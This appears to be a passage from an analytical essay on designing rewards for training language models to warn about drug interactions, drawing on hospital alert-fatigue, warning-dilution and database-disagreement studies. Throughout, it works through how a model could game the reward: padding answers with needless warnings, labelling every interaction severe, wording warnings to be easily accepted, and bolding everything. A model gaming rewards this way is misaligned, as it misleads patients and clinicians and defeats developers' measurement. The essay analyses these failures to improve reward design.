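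Fatigue is more plausible among people who use a model every day, such as a clinician who checks each prescription with it. Some warnings also recur across unrelated conversations. Flathers and colleagues, for example, found advice to see a professional in most answers about mental health. One can infer from the hospital evidence that a person who has read that advice many times may skip it when it is urgent.

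Most hospital alerts stop the doctor's work until she responds, while a reader can skip a model's warning without clicking anything. That makes the model's warning less annoying but easier to miss. It also leaves no record of whether anyone read it, so a developer has nothing like an override rate to show that readers are ignoring warnings.

A doctor who saw twenty warnings for every patient would soon stop reading them, and might complain to the hospital. A model trained against a drug-interaction checker gets no comparable feedback unless the developer adds a penalty for taking up the reader's time.

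### Dilution within one answer

Needless warnings can weaken a serious one even if the reader sees the list only once. Psychologists have found that people who see a mixture of strong and weak evidence often reach a milder conclusion than people who see only the strong evidence. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested this "dilution effect" on drug side effects in six experiments with 3,059 people in the US.

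Some participants saw or heard only a drug's major side effects. Others got the same list with a few minor ones added. Both groups then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7. These are the results of the five main experiments:

| Drug and format | People compared | Major only | Major and minor | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
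| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Invented sleeping drug, short text | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

The two versions of the Cymbalta advertisement differed by only the three seconds it took to mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Across all six experiments, the effect was small but consistent, with an average difference of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366).

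Sivanathan and Kakkar's explanation is that people average the items on a list when they should add them up. If a reader rated a severe interaction 9 out of 10, a moderate one 5 and a minor one 1, the three interactions that need action in the invented patient would average 7.7, while the full list of 20 would average 3.0. A rubric with additive scoring gives the full list the higher score, so the model would earn more reward for the list that alarms the reader less.

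Real readers don't simply average the side effects. The text about the invented sleeping drug listed four major side effects and two minor ones, headache and dry mouth. If people had given all six equal weight and rated the minor ones at 2, the overall rating would have dropped from 5.85 to about 4.6, but it dropped only to 5.52. We also can't tell from these experiments whether dilution gets worse when a list contains 17 needless items instead of two or three.

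A person asked how serious a drug's side effects are could reasonably give a lower answer for a list that includes dry mouth, so a lower rating may not be a mistake. But in four of the experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, and the longer list lowered that rating too.

Mourali and Yang answer the objection better in *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making* (2023), because they varied the probability of side effects. In one design, described in *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, a drug carried a 30% chance of abdominal cramps, either alone or with an additional 1% chance of blurry vision. People judged the drug less risky with the added chance of blurry vision, even though this made it riskier. Across eight studies with 5,152 people, adding a low risk to a high one also made people more likely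 to say they would take the drug. Being good with numbers didn't seem to protect them, according to the University of Calgary's *Haskayne researcher finds better ways to communicate a medication's risks* (2022).

Research by Daniella Kupor, described in Boston University's *Danger! Danger!*, similarly found that a drug that might cause seizures seemed less threatening when its list of side effects also included congestion and fatigue.

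### Do readers miss the severe warnings?

Dilution differs from the fourth step of the hospital argument because a reader can notice a severe warning and still underrate it. People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the major side effects than people who heard the shorter version (3.18 against 2.78). But remembering more was associated with a higher severity rating only among people who heard the shorter version.

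Longer lists may be harder to remember. In *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018) showed television advertisements to three groups of 500 people who reported having depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Some saw the full list of risks, and others saw only the serious ones and those a patient could act on. The shorter list cut the risks from 17 to 8 for the depression drug, from 11 to 6 for the insomnia drug and from 6 to 4 for the cholesterol drug (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*). In all three groups, people who saw the shorter list recalled the important risks better.

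This supports the hospital argument better than the Cymbalta result does. The two results may not conflict, since the Cymbalta advertisement had only three extra items. However, the shorter list changed how severe the risks seemed in only one of Betts and colleagues' three groups, so dilution did not appear consistently across them.

Putting the severe warning first may not prevent dilution. In a separate test with about 200 people, Sivanathan and Kakkar found no significant difference between listing the minor side effects before or after the major ones. Formatting worked better. When the major side effects of the invented sleeping drug appeared in larger, bold red type, people rated the full list at 5.84, almost exactly the same as the list without minor effects. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, has asked the drug regulator for a similar approach in broadcast advertisements, which would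 make severe risks more prominent and keep the other required risks. A model could format its answers this way, but a checker that only searches for drug names would not score them any higher.

### Long lists can also frighten people

A patient who reads too many warnings might stop taking a medicine she needs. We can learn little about this danger from hospital studies, because doctors mostly respond to excess alerts by carrying on with the prescription.

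In *Too much side effect information 'reduces medication uptake'*, Barker and Faasse (2024) describe their experiment with a fictitious drug. People were less willing to take it after reading about 26 side effects, or none, than after reading about one or four. *Patient information leaflets* reports focus groups in which fear was the emotion people most often associated with the leaflets' overall appearance. Barker and Faasse also cite a study in which as many as 62% of patients stopped their medicine after reading the leaflet. For someone who takes warfarin to prevent a stroke, stopping could be as dangerous as a drug interaction.

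These findings seem to contradict the dilution experiments, in which extra side effects made a drug seem safer. The number of side effects added may explain the difference. Adding two or three minor ones might make a short list seem less serious, while a list of 26 might be alarming in itself. Nobody tested that explanation in these experiments.

The evidence that dilution changes what people do is also limited. Sivanathan and Kakkar found no direct effect of dilution on how attractive people found the drug in the Cymbalta, Lunesta and sleeping-drug experiments. They inferred an indirect effect because people who rated the side effects as milder also liked the drug more. Mourali and Yang measured what people said they would do, but nobody in either set of experiments took a drug.

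All of this research used advertisements, leaflets or hypothetical drugs, and most participants were ordinary consumers. Clinicians may be better at ignoring minor items. People reading a chatbot's answer can also ask which warning matters most, which they can't do with a leaflet. The experiments make it plausible that over-warning by a model would do harm after a single reading, but they don't show how much, or whether false reassurance or needless fear would be the bigger problem.

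### The case for training on override records

Hospitals have large records of warnings that doctors dismissed, and a developer could use these records to teach a model which warnings to leave out. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues against treating overrides as system failures and considers them a valuable signal. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the record shows which of the two actions the clinician preferred for that patient.

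Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, uses data of the same form. People compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Learning from Disagreement*, overrides have advantages over ordinary comparisons because the person choosing is an expert, the choice has real consequences, and researchers can observe what happens to the patient.

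This is a reasonable argument for recommendations such as "start drug A", where a clinician who disagrees might choose drug B. It fits interaction alerts less well, because a doctor who overrides one usually keeps the original order. Many of the doctors in Medina said they would follow the advice in the alert they were overriding. Training a model to drop those warnings would teach it the opposite of what the doctors said.

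### Why overrides make poor labels

Override records contain little information if clinicians dismiss nearly every alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023, of which clinicians accepted 1,074. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. When the prescribed drug was exactly the one in the patient's allergy record, they still overrode 98.7%.

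A model that always predicted an override would be correct for 98.9% of these responses. If the developer then used those predictions to decide when to warn, the model would never warn about an allergy.

Many of the overrides were probably sensible, since in 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before. But the override records don't distinguish those cases from dangerous ones. The stated reasons may not help much either. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The researchers warn that machine learning based on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions.

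Interaction alerts usually have lower override rates, so their records may be more informative. A model trained on them could still learn the wrong thing. Suppose it gains a point when a doctor accepts its alert and loses a point when the doctor overrides it. In the outpatient study from Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts and 29% of duplicate-drug alerts. At those rates, an interaction alert would lose 0.20 points on average and a duplicate-drug alert would gain 0.42, so the model would learn to keep the duplicate-drug alerts and drop the interaction alerts.

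However, reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate. If they were right, doctors had wrongly dismissed about 53% of all the interaction alerts (88% of the 60% they overrode), and training would remove the warnings that doctors most needed to take seriously. A model rewarded for acceptance may learn to warn only where doctors are likely to agree. It could also word its warnings so that they are effortless to accept, for example by recommending a blood test that the ward already does every day.

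Override records also cover only the alerts that the software raised. If its database omits an interaction, doctors never see a warning to accept or dismiss, so a model can't learn from these records to find interactions the software missed.

### Better information from the same records

Chart reviewers can separate good overrides from bad ones, though their work is slow and their criteria vary between studies. A good patient outcome doesn't prove that the override was right, because most patients who take a risky combination will not be seriously harmed.

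The patient's history before an alert may be more useful than the doctor's response to it. In the Alabama study, 52% of alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that hospitals could suppress many such alerts, because the patient probably tolerates the drug. They think the same approach might work for interaction alerts.

A model could use this information without learning to imitate the doctor's dismissal. It would still need to check for changes, because a patient who tolerated a combination last year may have since developed kidney failure. The Alabama researchers assumed that a patient who had received a drug had tolerated it, but an earlier reaction may have been subtle, delayed or missing from the record.

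## Does weighting warnings by severity remove the incentive?

Giving severe interactions more points than minor ones increases the penalty for omitting a severe one, but it doesn't remove the incentive to list everything, because each minor warning still adds to the score. Hospitals instead use severity to decide which alerts a doctor sees and how hard those alerts are to ignore.

### How hospitals tier their alerts

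Tiering means presenting an alert according to the severity of the interaction. A common design has three levels:

- Severe interactions interrupt the doctor. Some systems refuse the order until the doctor removes one of the drugs, which designers call a hard stop.
- Moderate interactions appear on the screen as a note, and the doctor can carry on without clicking anything.
- Minor interactions stay hidden.

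Hospitals draw these lines in different places, and some interrupt for moderate interactions too.

Someone has to decide which drug pairs belong in each severity tier. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which covers the top tier, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) note that there are no uniform criteria for judging how severe or well supported an interaction is.

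One study tried to identify low-severity alerts that need not interrupt anyone. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*, the researchers examined 4,077 drug pairs that had produced 158,794 alerts in six months, and looked for the pairs whose alerts doctors overrode most. A high override rate is a reasonable way to find candidates for non-interruptive alerts, but experts still need to check each pair, since doctors also override alerts that matter.

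### Do doctors respond better to tiered alerts?

The best-known evidence for tiering compares two American teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, only one of which tiered its alerts. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from a year of records in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*.

| Alerts that doctors accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
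|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't measure how well the alerts persuaded doctors, because the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital were hard stops that doctors could not override.

The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the same figures, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That's plausible, but the hospitals weren't randomly assigned to use tiering, so they may also have differed in their doctors, patients and software.

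Doctors at the untiered hospital accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones, even though their software presented both the same way. So they could already tell the two apart to some extent, but they still overrode two thirds of the most severe alerts.

Reviews disagree about whether tiering works. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found three studies that measured the effect of severity tiers. In all three, acceptance was higher with tiering or for the more severe tiers. One of those studies also changed several other things, including the design of the alerts and how long the software kept checking a drug.

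Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies and found no clear benefit from tiering. They excluded hard stops, as well as studies that changed a whole alert system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts. These exclusions remove some of the results most favorable to tiering.

Hussain and colleagues counted an alert as accepted only if the doctor changed the prescription. They didn't count a promise to monitor the patient, because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases. If the doctors in Medina behaved similarly, many of those who chose "will monitor as recommended" did not monitor.

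The one change that seemed to help, used in several studies, was alerting a pharmacist, who decided whether to raise the problem with the doctor. Doctors changed the prescription after 39% of pop-up alerts, compared with 62% of the alternatives, which included alerts to pharmacists, faxes and letters. Only four of the 22 systems in this comparison relied on pharmacists, and those mostly covered areas like antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney disease. But the result makes sense, since a pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts before the doctor sees them.

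### Showing fewer alerts

Hospitals can also switch off all alerts of a given severity. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The researchers looked at orders that triggered a single alert to see which kind of alert doctors were responding to.

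| Interaction alerts on single-alert orders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. Suppose doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. If the number of severe alerts stayed about the same, removing the intermediate ones would produce the rates in the table without any doctor paying more attention.

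Doctors did not respond better to other alerts once there were fewer interruptions, though the hospital had also hoped for this. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides stronger evidence. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) limited alerts to drug combinations considered high-risk in that setting. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units eventually switch to the new system, but in random order.

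The trial included 9,887 patients. Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjusting for differences between the units and their patients, Bakker and colleagues estimated that the tailored alerts reduced high-risk combinations by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

This trial is the best evidence that showing only relevant alerts changes what patients receive. However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the comparison is between tailored alerts and no alerts. The main outcome was also the number of risky combinations, not the number of patients harmed.

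Tailoring also uses more information than a severity tier does. Intensive care units monitor heart rhythms continuously, so an alert that recommends heart monitoring may be useful for an outpatient but pointless in intensive care, even though the interaction is equally severe in both settings.

### Irrelevant alerts in the top tier

A severe label doesn't guarantee that an alert is relevant. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination, two types of anticoagulant. The researchers blame false alarms on software that compared drugs over too long a period and didn't use test results, such as heart rhythm measurements.

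Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those. So most were apparently acceptable, even though the alerts were in the highest tier.

Some pairs may not belong in the top tier. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, studied the most severe category of alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The most common drug pair in the top tier (tier X) was clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, with a proton pump inhibitor. This pair accounted for about a tenth of the 6,498 interaction alerts. Studies disagree about whether the combination causes more heart problems, and the risk may depend on which proton pump inhibitor the patient takes. Naeem and colleagues recommend downgrading the alert, and estimate that this and similar refinements would remove about 32% of all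 the alerts they studied, which also covered doses and allergies.

Making alerts harder to override doesn't show whether they are relevant either. Doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan must get a password, which changes daily, from a pharmacist before they can prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 such alerts in a year after removing repeats. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders and got a password for the other 111 (65.3%).

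Each override required a conversation with a pharmacist, so these were unlikely to have been careless clicks. Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded harm from any of the 111 prescriptions, in records covering up to 28 months. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if the combinations harmed 2% of patients, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no harm in 111 cases.

The password stopped some dangerous prescriptions, such as an antifungal drug with the sedative triazolam. But the pair that doctors cancelled most often was an antidiarrhoeal with an iron supplement, which Nasuhara and colleagues describe as low-risk. A strong barrier can deter low-risk prescriptions as well as dangerous ones, so its benefit depends on which drug pairs it covers.

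### Adding weights to the reward

A developer can build severity into a reward by weighting each interaction by its tier. In the invented case, the patient's eight medicines have 20 listed interactions: 2 severe, 6 moderate and 12 minor. If these are worth 10, 3 and 1 points each, the total is 20 + 18 + 12, or 50.

| What the answer names | Equal weights | Weights of 10, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The three pairs that need action | 3/20 (15%) | 23/50 (46%) |
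| All severe and moderate pairs | 8/20 (40%) | 38/50 (76%) |
| Only the minor pairs | 12/20 (60%) | 12/50 (24%) |
| Everything except one severe pair | 19/20 (95%) | 40/50 (80%) |
| All 20 listed pairs | 20/20 (100%) | 50/50 (100%) |

The weights fix the most absurd result, since an answer that names only trivial interactions now scores about half as high as one that names the three important ones. An answer that leaves out a severe interaction now loses 20% of the total score, up from 5%. This helps because models do miss serious interactions.

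But the exhaustive answer still scores more than twice as high as the selective one. Even an answer that misses a severe interaction but lists everything else easily beats the selective answer.

Different weights can't reverse this order. Adding an unpenalized warning still never lowers the expected score unless the warning's weight is negative.

Hospital tiering keeps minor alerts off the screen, whereas giving a minor interaction one point still encourages the model to mention it. A weight of zero would be closer to what hospitals do. In the invented case, this would remove the points for the twelve minor warnings and reduce the total to 38. The selective answer would score 23/38, or 61%, because the five needless moderate warnings would still be worth 15 points.

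Tiers describe pairs of drugs, so they still miss whether a warning is relevant to a particular patient. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit. Doctors had already dealt with the others, or the alerts weren't relevant. For alerts that advised adjusting a dose, the proportion was about one in fifty. A reward that gave these alerts a high weight would mostly encourage warnings about problems that someone had already handled.

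Suppose a developer solved this too, by asking clinicians to mark the warnings each patient needs and giving every other warning a weight of zero. The selective answer and the exhaustive answer would both score 100%. The model would have no reason to add needless warnings if it knew exactly which ones counted, but when unsure, it should still include any that might count, because unneeded warnings don't lower its score. Making the selective answer score higher requires a penalty or a limit on how much the model can say.

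### Would steeper weights help?

Making severe interactions worth much more reduces the share of the score that comes from trivial ones. If each severe interaction were worth 100 points, the selective answer would score 203/230, or 88%. The exhaustive answer would gain only 12 percentage points from its 17 needless warnings.

This might seem too small an advantage to affect training. But GRPO scales each answer's lead by the spread of the group's scores, so the training signal for answer *i* is

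$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r* is the answer's score, *r̄* is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation.

Suppose eight sampled answers all name both severe interactions and the same moderate ones, but name 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 minor interactions. Each minor warning is worth 2% of the total with weights of 10, 3 and 1, and about 0.4% if the weight for severe interactions is raised to 100. In both cases, the longest answer scores 1.63 standard deviations above the average, so training encourages it equally. The smaller weight cancels out because it shrinks the differences between the scores and their standard deviation by the same factor.

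Severity weights therefore matter most when some answers in the group miss a severe interaction. Naming that interaction then affects the scores more than anything else, so the policy learns to name it. Once every answer names it, only the minor warnings separate the scores, and training favours the longer lists.

Random errors by the judge would partly obscure this effect, because wrongly denying credit for a severe interaction could outweigh the small differences from minor warnings. A developer could also make training less sensitive to those differences by leaving out the division by the spread. Either might slow the drift towards longer answers, but the score would still rise with each extra warning. Reweighting did not help in one experiment with general medical rubrics.

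Weights are more useful alongside a strict limit on the number of warnings. If an answer can contain only five, then five minor interactions score 5 points, while the two severe and three moderate ones score 29. Training then favors leaving out minor interactions, because each one takes the place of a warning that scores more. With equal weights, any five of these interactions would score the same, so the limit would not favor the severe ones.

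The limit must still depend on the patient, because a limit of five would leave out two warnings that a patient with seven dangerous interactions needs. A patient with no dangerous interactions needs no warnings, but the policy would still earn points by giving five. The tier weights also can't be used to tell which of the six moderate interactions needs action.

### Calling every interaction major

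A weighted reward can train a model to exaggerate. Suppose the criteria for severe interactions require the answer to describe the combination as dangerous, while the criteria for the others only require it to name the pair. A policy that calls all 20 interactions dangerous gets full marks without distinguishing the two severe ones from the rest.

This would undo the benefit of tiering, because if every warning says "major", patients and doctors can't use the labels to tell which warnings matter most. The list would also be more frightening than an untiered one. Models can exaggerate severity even without this incentive, as ChatGPT-5 did with the tier C pairs it flagged in intensive care.

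The judge could give credit for a warning only if its stated severity matches the database. This would reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but if a correct label earns more credit for severe interactions, training should still favor overstating severity when the model is unsure.

Let *q* be the probability that an interaction is major, and suppose that it is otherwise moderate. Calling it major earns 10*q* points on average, and calling it moderate earns 3(1 − *q*). "Major" is the better choice when

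$$10q > 3(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{3}{13} \approx 23\%$$

So the policy would call the interaction major even if it were three times as likely to be moderate as major. If the alternative were a minor interaction worth one point, the threshold would be 9%.

A developer could avoid this by scoring the label separately. Naming the interaction would earn points according to its tier, and a correct label would earn the same small bonus in every tier. The best strategy would then be to give the label most likely to be right.

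But some caution about severity is reasonable. If a combination has a 30% chance of being dangerous, a doctor would want to know before prescribing it. The most useful answer would explain the uncertainty and suggest how to check. A judge that only checks for the correct label gives no credit for this, so the developer would need a separate criterion to reward it.

### Putting the severe warning first

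The weighted reward described so far gives the same score wherever a warning appears, so an answer could describe eighteen moderate and minor interactions and mention the two severe ones only near the end. A developer could give extra points for putting the severe warnings first.

Suppose listing the severe interactions first is worth 10 points in the invented case, which raises the total to 60. A selective answer that does this scores 33/60, or 55%. An exhaustive answer in the right order scores 60/60. The rule makes the long answer easier to use but doesn't reward the model for shortening it.

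If the criterion requires only that the severe interactions appear in the opening paragraph, a model could meet it by naming all 20 pairs there. A better version would require the severe warnings to come first and to say what the patient should do.

Ordering warnings better may not be enough to help readers, because formatting counteracted dilution in Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments and order did not. A developer could reward prominent formatting, but the model might then put every warning in bold. The criterion would also have to check that the answer leaves prominent formatting off minor warnings.

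### Databases disagree about severity

Weights and labels both depend on a reliable severity grade, and databases often disagree about severity. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex and Lexicomp, which are subscription services for clinicians, and Drugs.com, which is free. The patients took an average of about nine medicines each.

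The three databases listed 1,143 different interacting pairs between them:

- 799 pairs (69.9%) appeared in only one database
- 237 pairs (20.7%) appeared in two
- 107 pairs (9.4%) appeared in all three

Shareef and colleagues cite earlier comparisons from Germany, France and China in which the share common to all the databases was 18.9%, 13.0% and 4.9%. Overlap was low in all three, but the differences between countries don't mean much because the studies covered different drugs and databases.

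All three databases had 107 pairs in common but gave the same severity grade to only 39 of them, 10 major and 29 moderate. The kappa score for severity was 0.16, barely better than chance.

The choice of database would therefore change the reward substantially. The last two columns of this table apply the weights of 10, 3 and 1 to the same 107 pairs.

| Database | Major | Moderate | Minor | Total points | Share of points from major pairs |
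|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | 65 | 39 | 3 | 770 | 84% |
| Drugs.com | 24 | 78 | 5 | 479 | 50% |
| Lexicomp | 17 | 76 | 14 | 412 | 41% |

One example is clopidogrel with amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Micromedex lists the interaction as major and advises against the combination. Drugs.com lists it as moderate and recommends monitoring. Lexicomp lists it as minor, with no action needed. The same warning would earn 10, 3 or 1 points depending on the database, and a model trained to match one database's labels would be wrong according to the other two.

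Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison itself. Databases use different scales, so Shareef and colleagues had to translate the databases' terms into common categories, which they acknowledge could have affected the agreement scores. *Incidence of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions in a Limited and Stereotyped Prescription Setting* also compared databases with different scales. Medscape used four levels of warning, while Epocrates used five, plus a code for combinations that benefit the patient, so the researchers had to merge Epocrates's top two levels to match Medscape's. A developer who assigns weights to warnings has to make the same kind of choice.

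But translation can't explain why most pairs appear in only one database, or why one database lists a combination as one to avoid while another lists it as needing no action.

### What disagreement does to the reward

If a model can't predict how the checker will grade a pair, severity weights make guessing more rewarding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the database lists an obscure pair as severe and a 90% chance that it doesn't list it at all. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, naming the pair earns one point on average, the same as naming a minor interaction that is certain to be listed. With equal weights, the guess would earn a tenth as much as the certain interaction. Steeper weights, meant to focus the model on what matters, make such guesses even more valuable.

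Combining databases doesn't easily solve the problem. A developer worried about omissions might accept any interaction listed in at least one database. In Shareef and colleagues' sample, this gives 1,143 pairs, about twice as many as the longest single list. If the developer also takes the highest grade available for each pair, at least 65 of the 107 shared pairs count as major. Training then rewards the model for giving more warnings and for calling more of them serious.

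Requiring all three databases to agree has the opposite effect. It leaves 107 pairs, of which only 10 are major according to all three. A model trained on this list would have less reason to over-warn, but it would get no reward for naming a dangerous interaction that one database had missed. Agreement also isn't proof, since databases can draw on the same weak studies.

Clinicians could review the pairs on which the databases disagree and grade their severity for the patients the model is meant for. Among the shared pairs in this sample, there are 68 to review. Reviewing the 1,036 pairs that only one or two databases list would take far longer, but those are the pairs where the developer most needs to know whether a warning is worth giving.

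## What should an irrelevant warning cost?

A model should lose a few points for an irrelevant warning, far fewer than it gains for a needed warning about a severe interaction. In the invented case, any penalty makes the selective answer score higher than the exhaustive one. The size of the penalty matters when a model is unsure whether the patient needs a warning, because a large penalty would teach it to leave out rare dangers. Developers also have to identify which warnings are irrelevant, and most published penalties apply to something else, such as false claims or length.

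### Marking a warning as irrelevant

A reviewer can grade a warning by asking what someone should do differently for this patient because of it. If nothing should change, perhaps because someone has already dealt with the problem, the warning is irrelevant. A warning can be relevant even if today's prescription stays the same. For example, telling a patient on warfarin not to buy ibuprofen may keep her from taking it the next time her back hurts.

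A warning can be true but irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 hospital alerts, nearly all of high severity, and judged the content of 82.7% appropriate. That share can include alerts that didn't matter to the patient. The alerts that failed included 28 about patients who took a drug that can raise potassium together with a product, such as a laxative, that contains only a trace of potassium.

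Sometimes the patient's record lacks the fact that determines whether a warning is relevant. Reviewers then need a third label, "depends", and the model's most useful response is to ask for the missing fact or state the condition under which the warning applies. A developer who allows only "relevant" and "irrelevant" would end up penalizing the model for asking sensible questions.

Relevance also depends on the reader. One doctor interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* pointed out that anaesthetists constantly prescribe droperidol, prochlorperazine and ondansetron, while other doctors rarely do and might need the warning. A general practitioner thought alerts were useful for junior doctors, who often prescribe what they are told to. The reviewer therefore needs to know who asked the question as well as what the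 patient takes.

### Rules that use the patient's record

Software can do some of this marking. Hochheiser and colleagues describe decision trees for 14 interactions. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in one of three recommendations: take no special precautions, assess the risk and act if necessary, or combine the drugs only if the benefit outweighs the risk.

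Chou and colleagues wrote similar rules for eight pairs of drugs. Doctors at a hospital in Tucson, Arizona, had overridden the alerts for each pair more than 1,000 times in three months. The researchers ran the rules on three months of past records and compared the results with those of a basic checker that would show an alert whenever a patient took both drugs in a pair.

| Pair | Some of the facts that decide it | Alerts from a basic checker | Alerts the rules would remove |
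|---|---|---|---|
| Citalopram (an antidepressant) with another drug that can disturb the heart rhythm | Dose, age, potassium level, diuretics, heart disease | 849 | 849 (100%) |
| Fluconazole (an antifungal) with an opioid | Doses of both drugs | 282 | 282 (100%) |
| Fluconazole with a drug that suppresses the immune system | Dose and form of fluconazole, age | 350 | 37 (11%) |
| Warfarin with an antidepressant | NSAIDs, aspirin, past ulcer or gut bleeding | 468 | 4 (1%) |
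| Epinephrine with a beta-blocker | Dose and form of epinephrine, type of beta-blocker | 176 | 0 |
| The other three pairs together | Potassium level, form of the drug, dose | 895 | 412 (46%) |

The rules would remove 1,584 of the 3,020 alerts, or 52.4%. Most of that reduction comes from the first two pairs. The rules would remove only 24% of the alerts for the other six.

Considering the individual patient can also confirm a warning. For warfarin taken with an antidepressant, the rules classed 368 of 468 cases as combinations to avoid, although doctors at the hospital had often overridden alerts for this pair.

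The 100% figures warrant some caution. The records Chou and colleagues describe contain diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results, but the citalopram rule also uses a measurement from an electrocardiogram, so it may have missed some patients at higher risk.

The researchers tested the rules only on past records, so they couldn't measure how doctors would respond or whether patients would come to harm. They cite a before-and-after study by Muylle and colleagues that did measure one harm, high potassium. The hospital limited its interruptive alerts about potassium-raising drug combinations to patients whose recent potassium level was at least 5 millimoles per litre. These alerts fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant effect on the rate of high potassium.

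Showing prescribers the fact that determines whether an alert is relevant seems to help less than using that fact to filter alerts. In a randomised trial that Chou and colleagues describe, alerts displayed the patient's latest laboratory values but still appeared regardless of those values, and prescribers followed them no more often. A model similarly fails to use the record when it mentions a normal potassium level and then gives the full potassium warning.

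Fourteen decision trees cover very few of the pairs that a checker could flag. Shareef and colleagues found 1,143 different listed pairs in 130 prescriptions. Clinicians would have to mark most warnings by hand, at least at first.

### How large should the charge be?

Suppose a needed warning earns *w* points and a needless one costs *c*. Let *p* now stand for the probability that this patient needs the warning. (In the rule for free warnings, it was only the chance that the warning matched a criterion.) Adding the warning changes the expected number of points by

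$$\Delta = p\,w-(1-p)\,c$$

This is positive when *pw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{w+c}$$

The model should give the warning only if it is more likely to be needed than this threshold. Here are the thresholds for several charges, with the weights of 10, 3 and 1 used before:

| Charge for a needless warning | Severe (10 points) | Moderate (3 points) | Minor (1 point) |
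|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 77% | 91% |

A penalty of 1 for an irrelevant warning seems reasonable. The model would then mention a severe interaction even if the patient probably doesn't need the warning, but it would mention a minor one only if the patient probably does.

Developers can set the penalty for a needless warning by asking clinicians how many they would accept for one needed warning about a severe interaction. If they say ten, *c* should be a tenth of *w*. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that one alert in eleven justified action, which happens to be the same ratio of ten needless alerts to one needed. If all those alerts had been for severe interactions, a model that repeated every one would have scored zero, and could have done better only by working out which alerts mattered.

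### The eight medicines again

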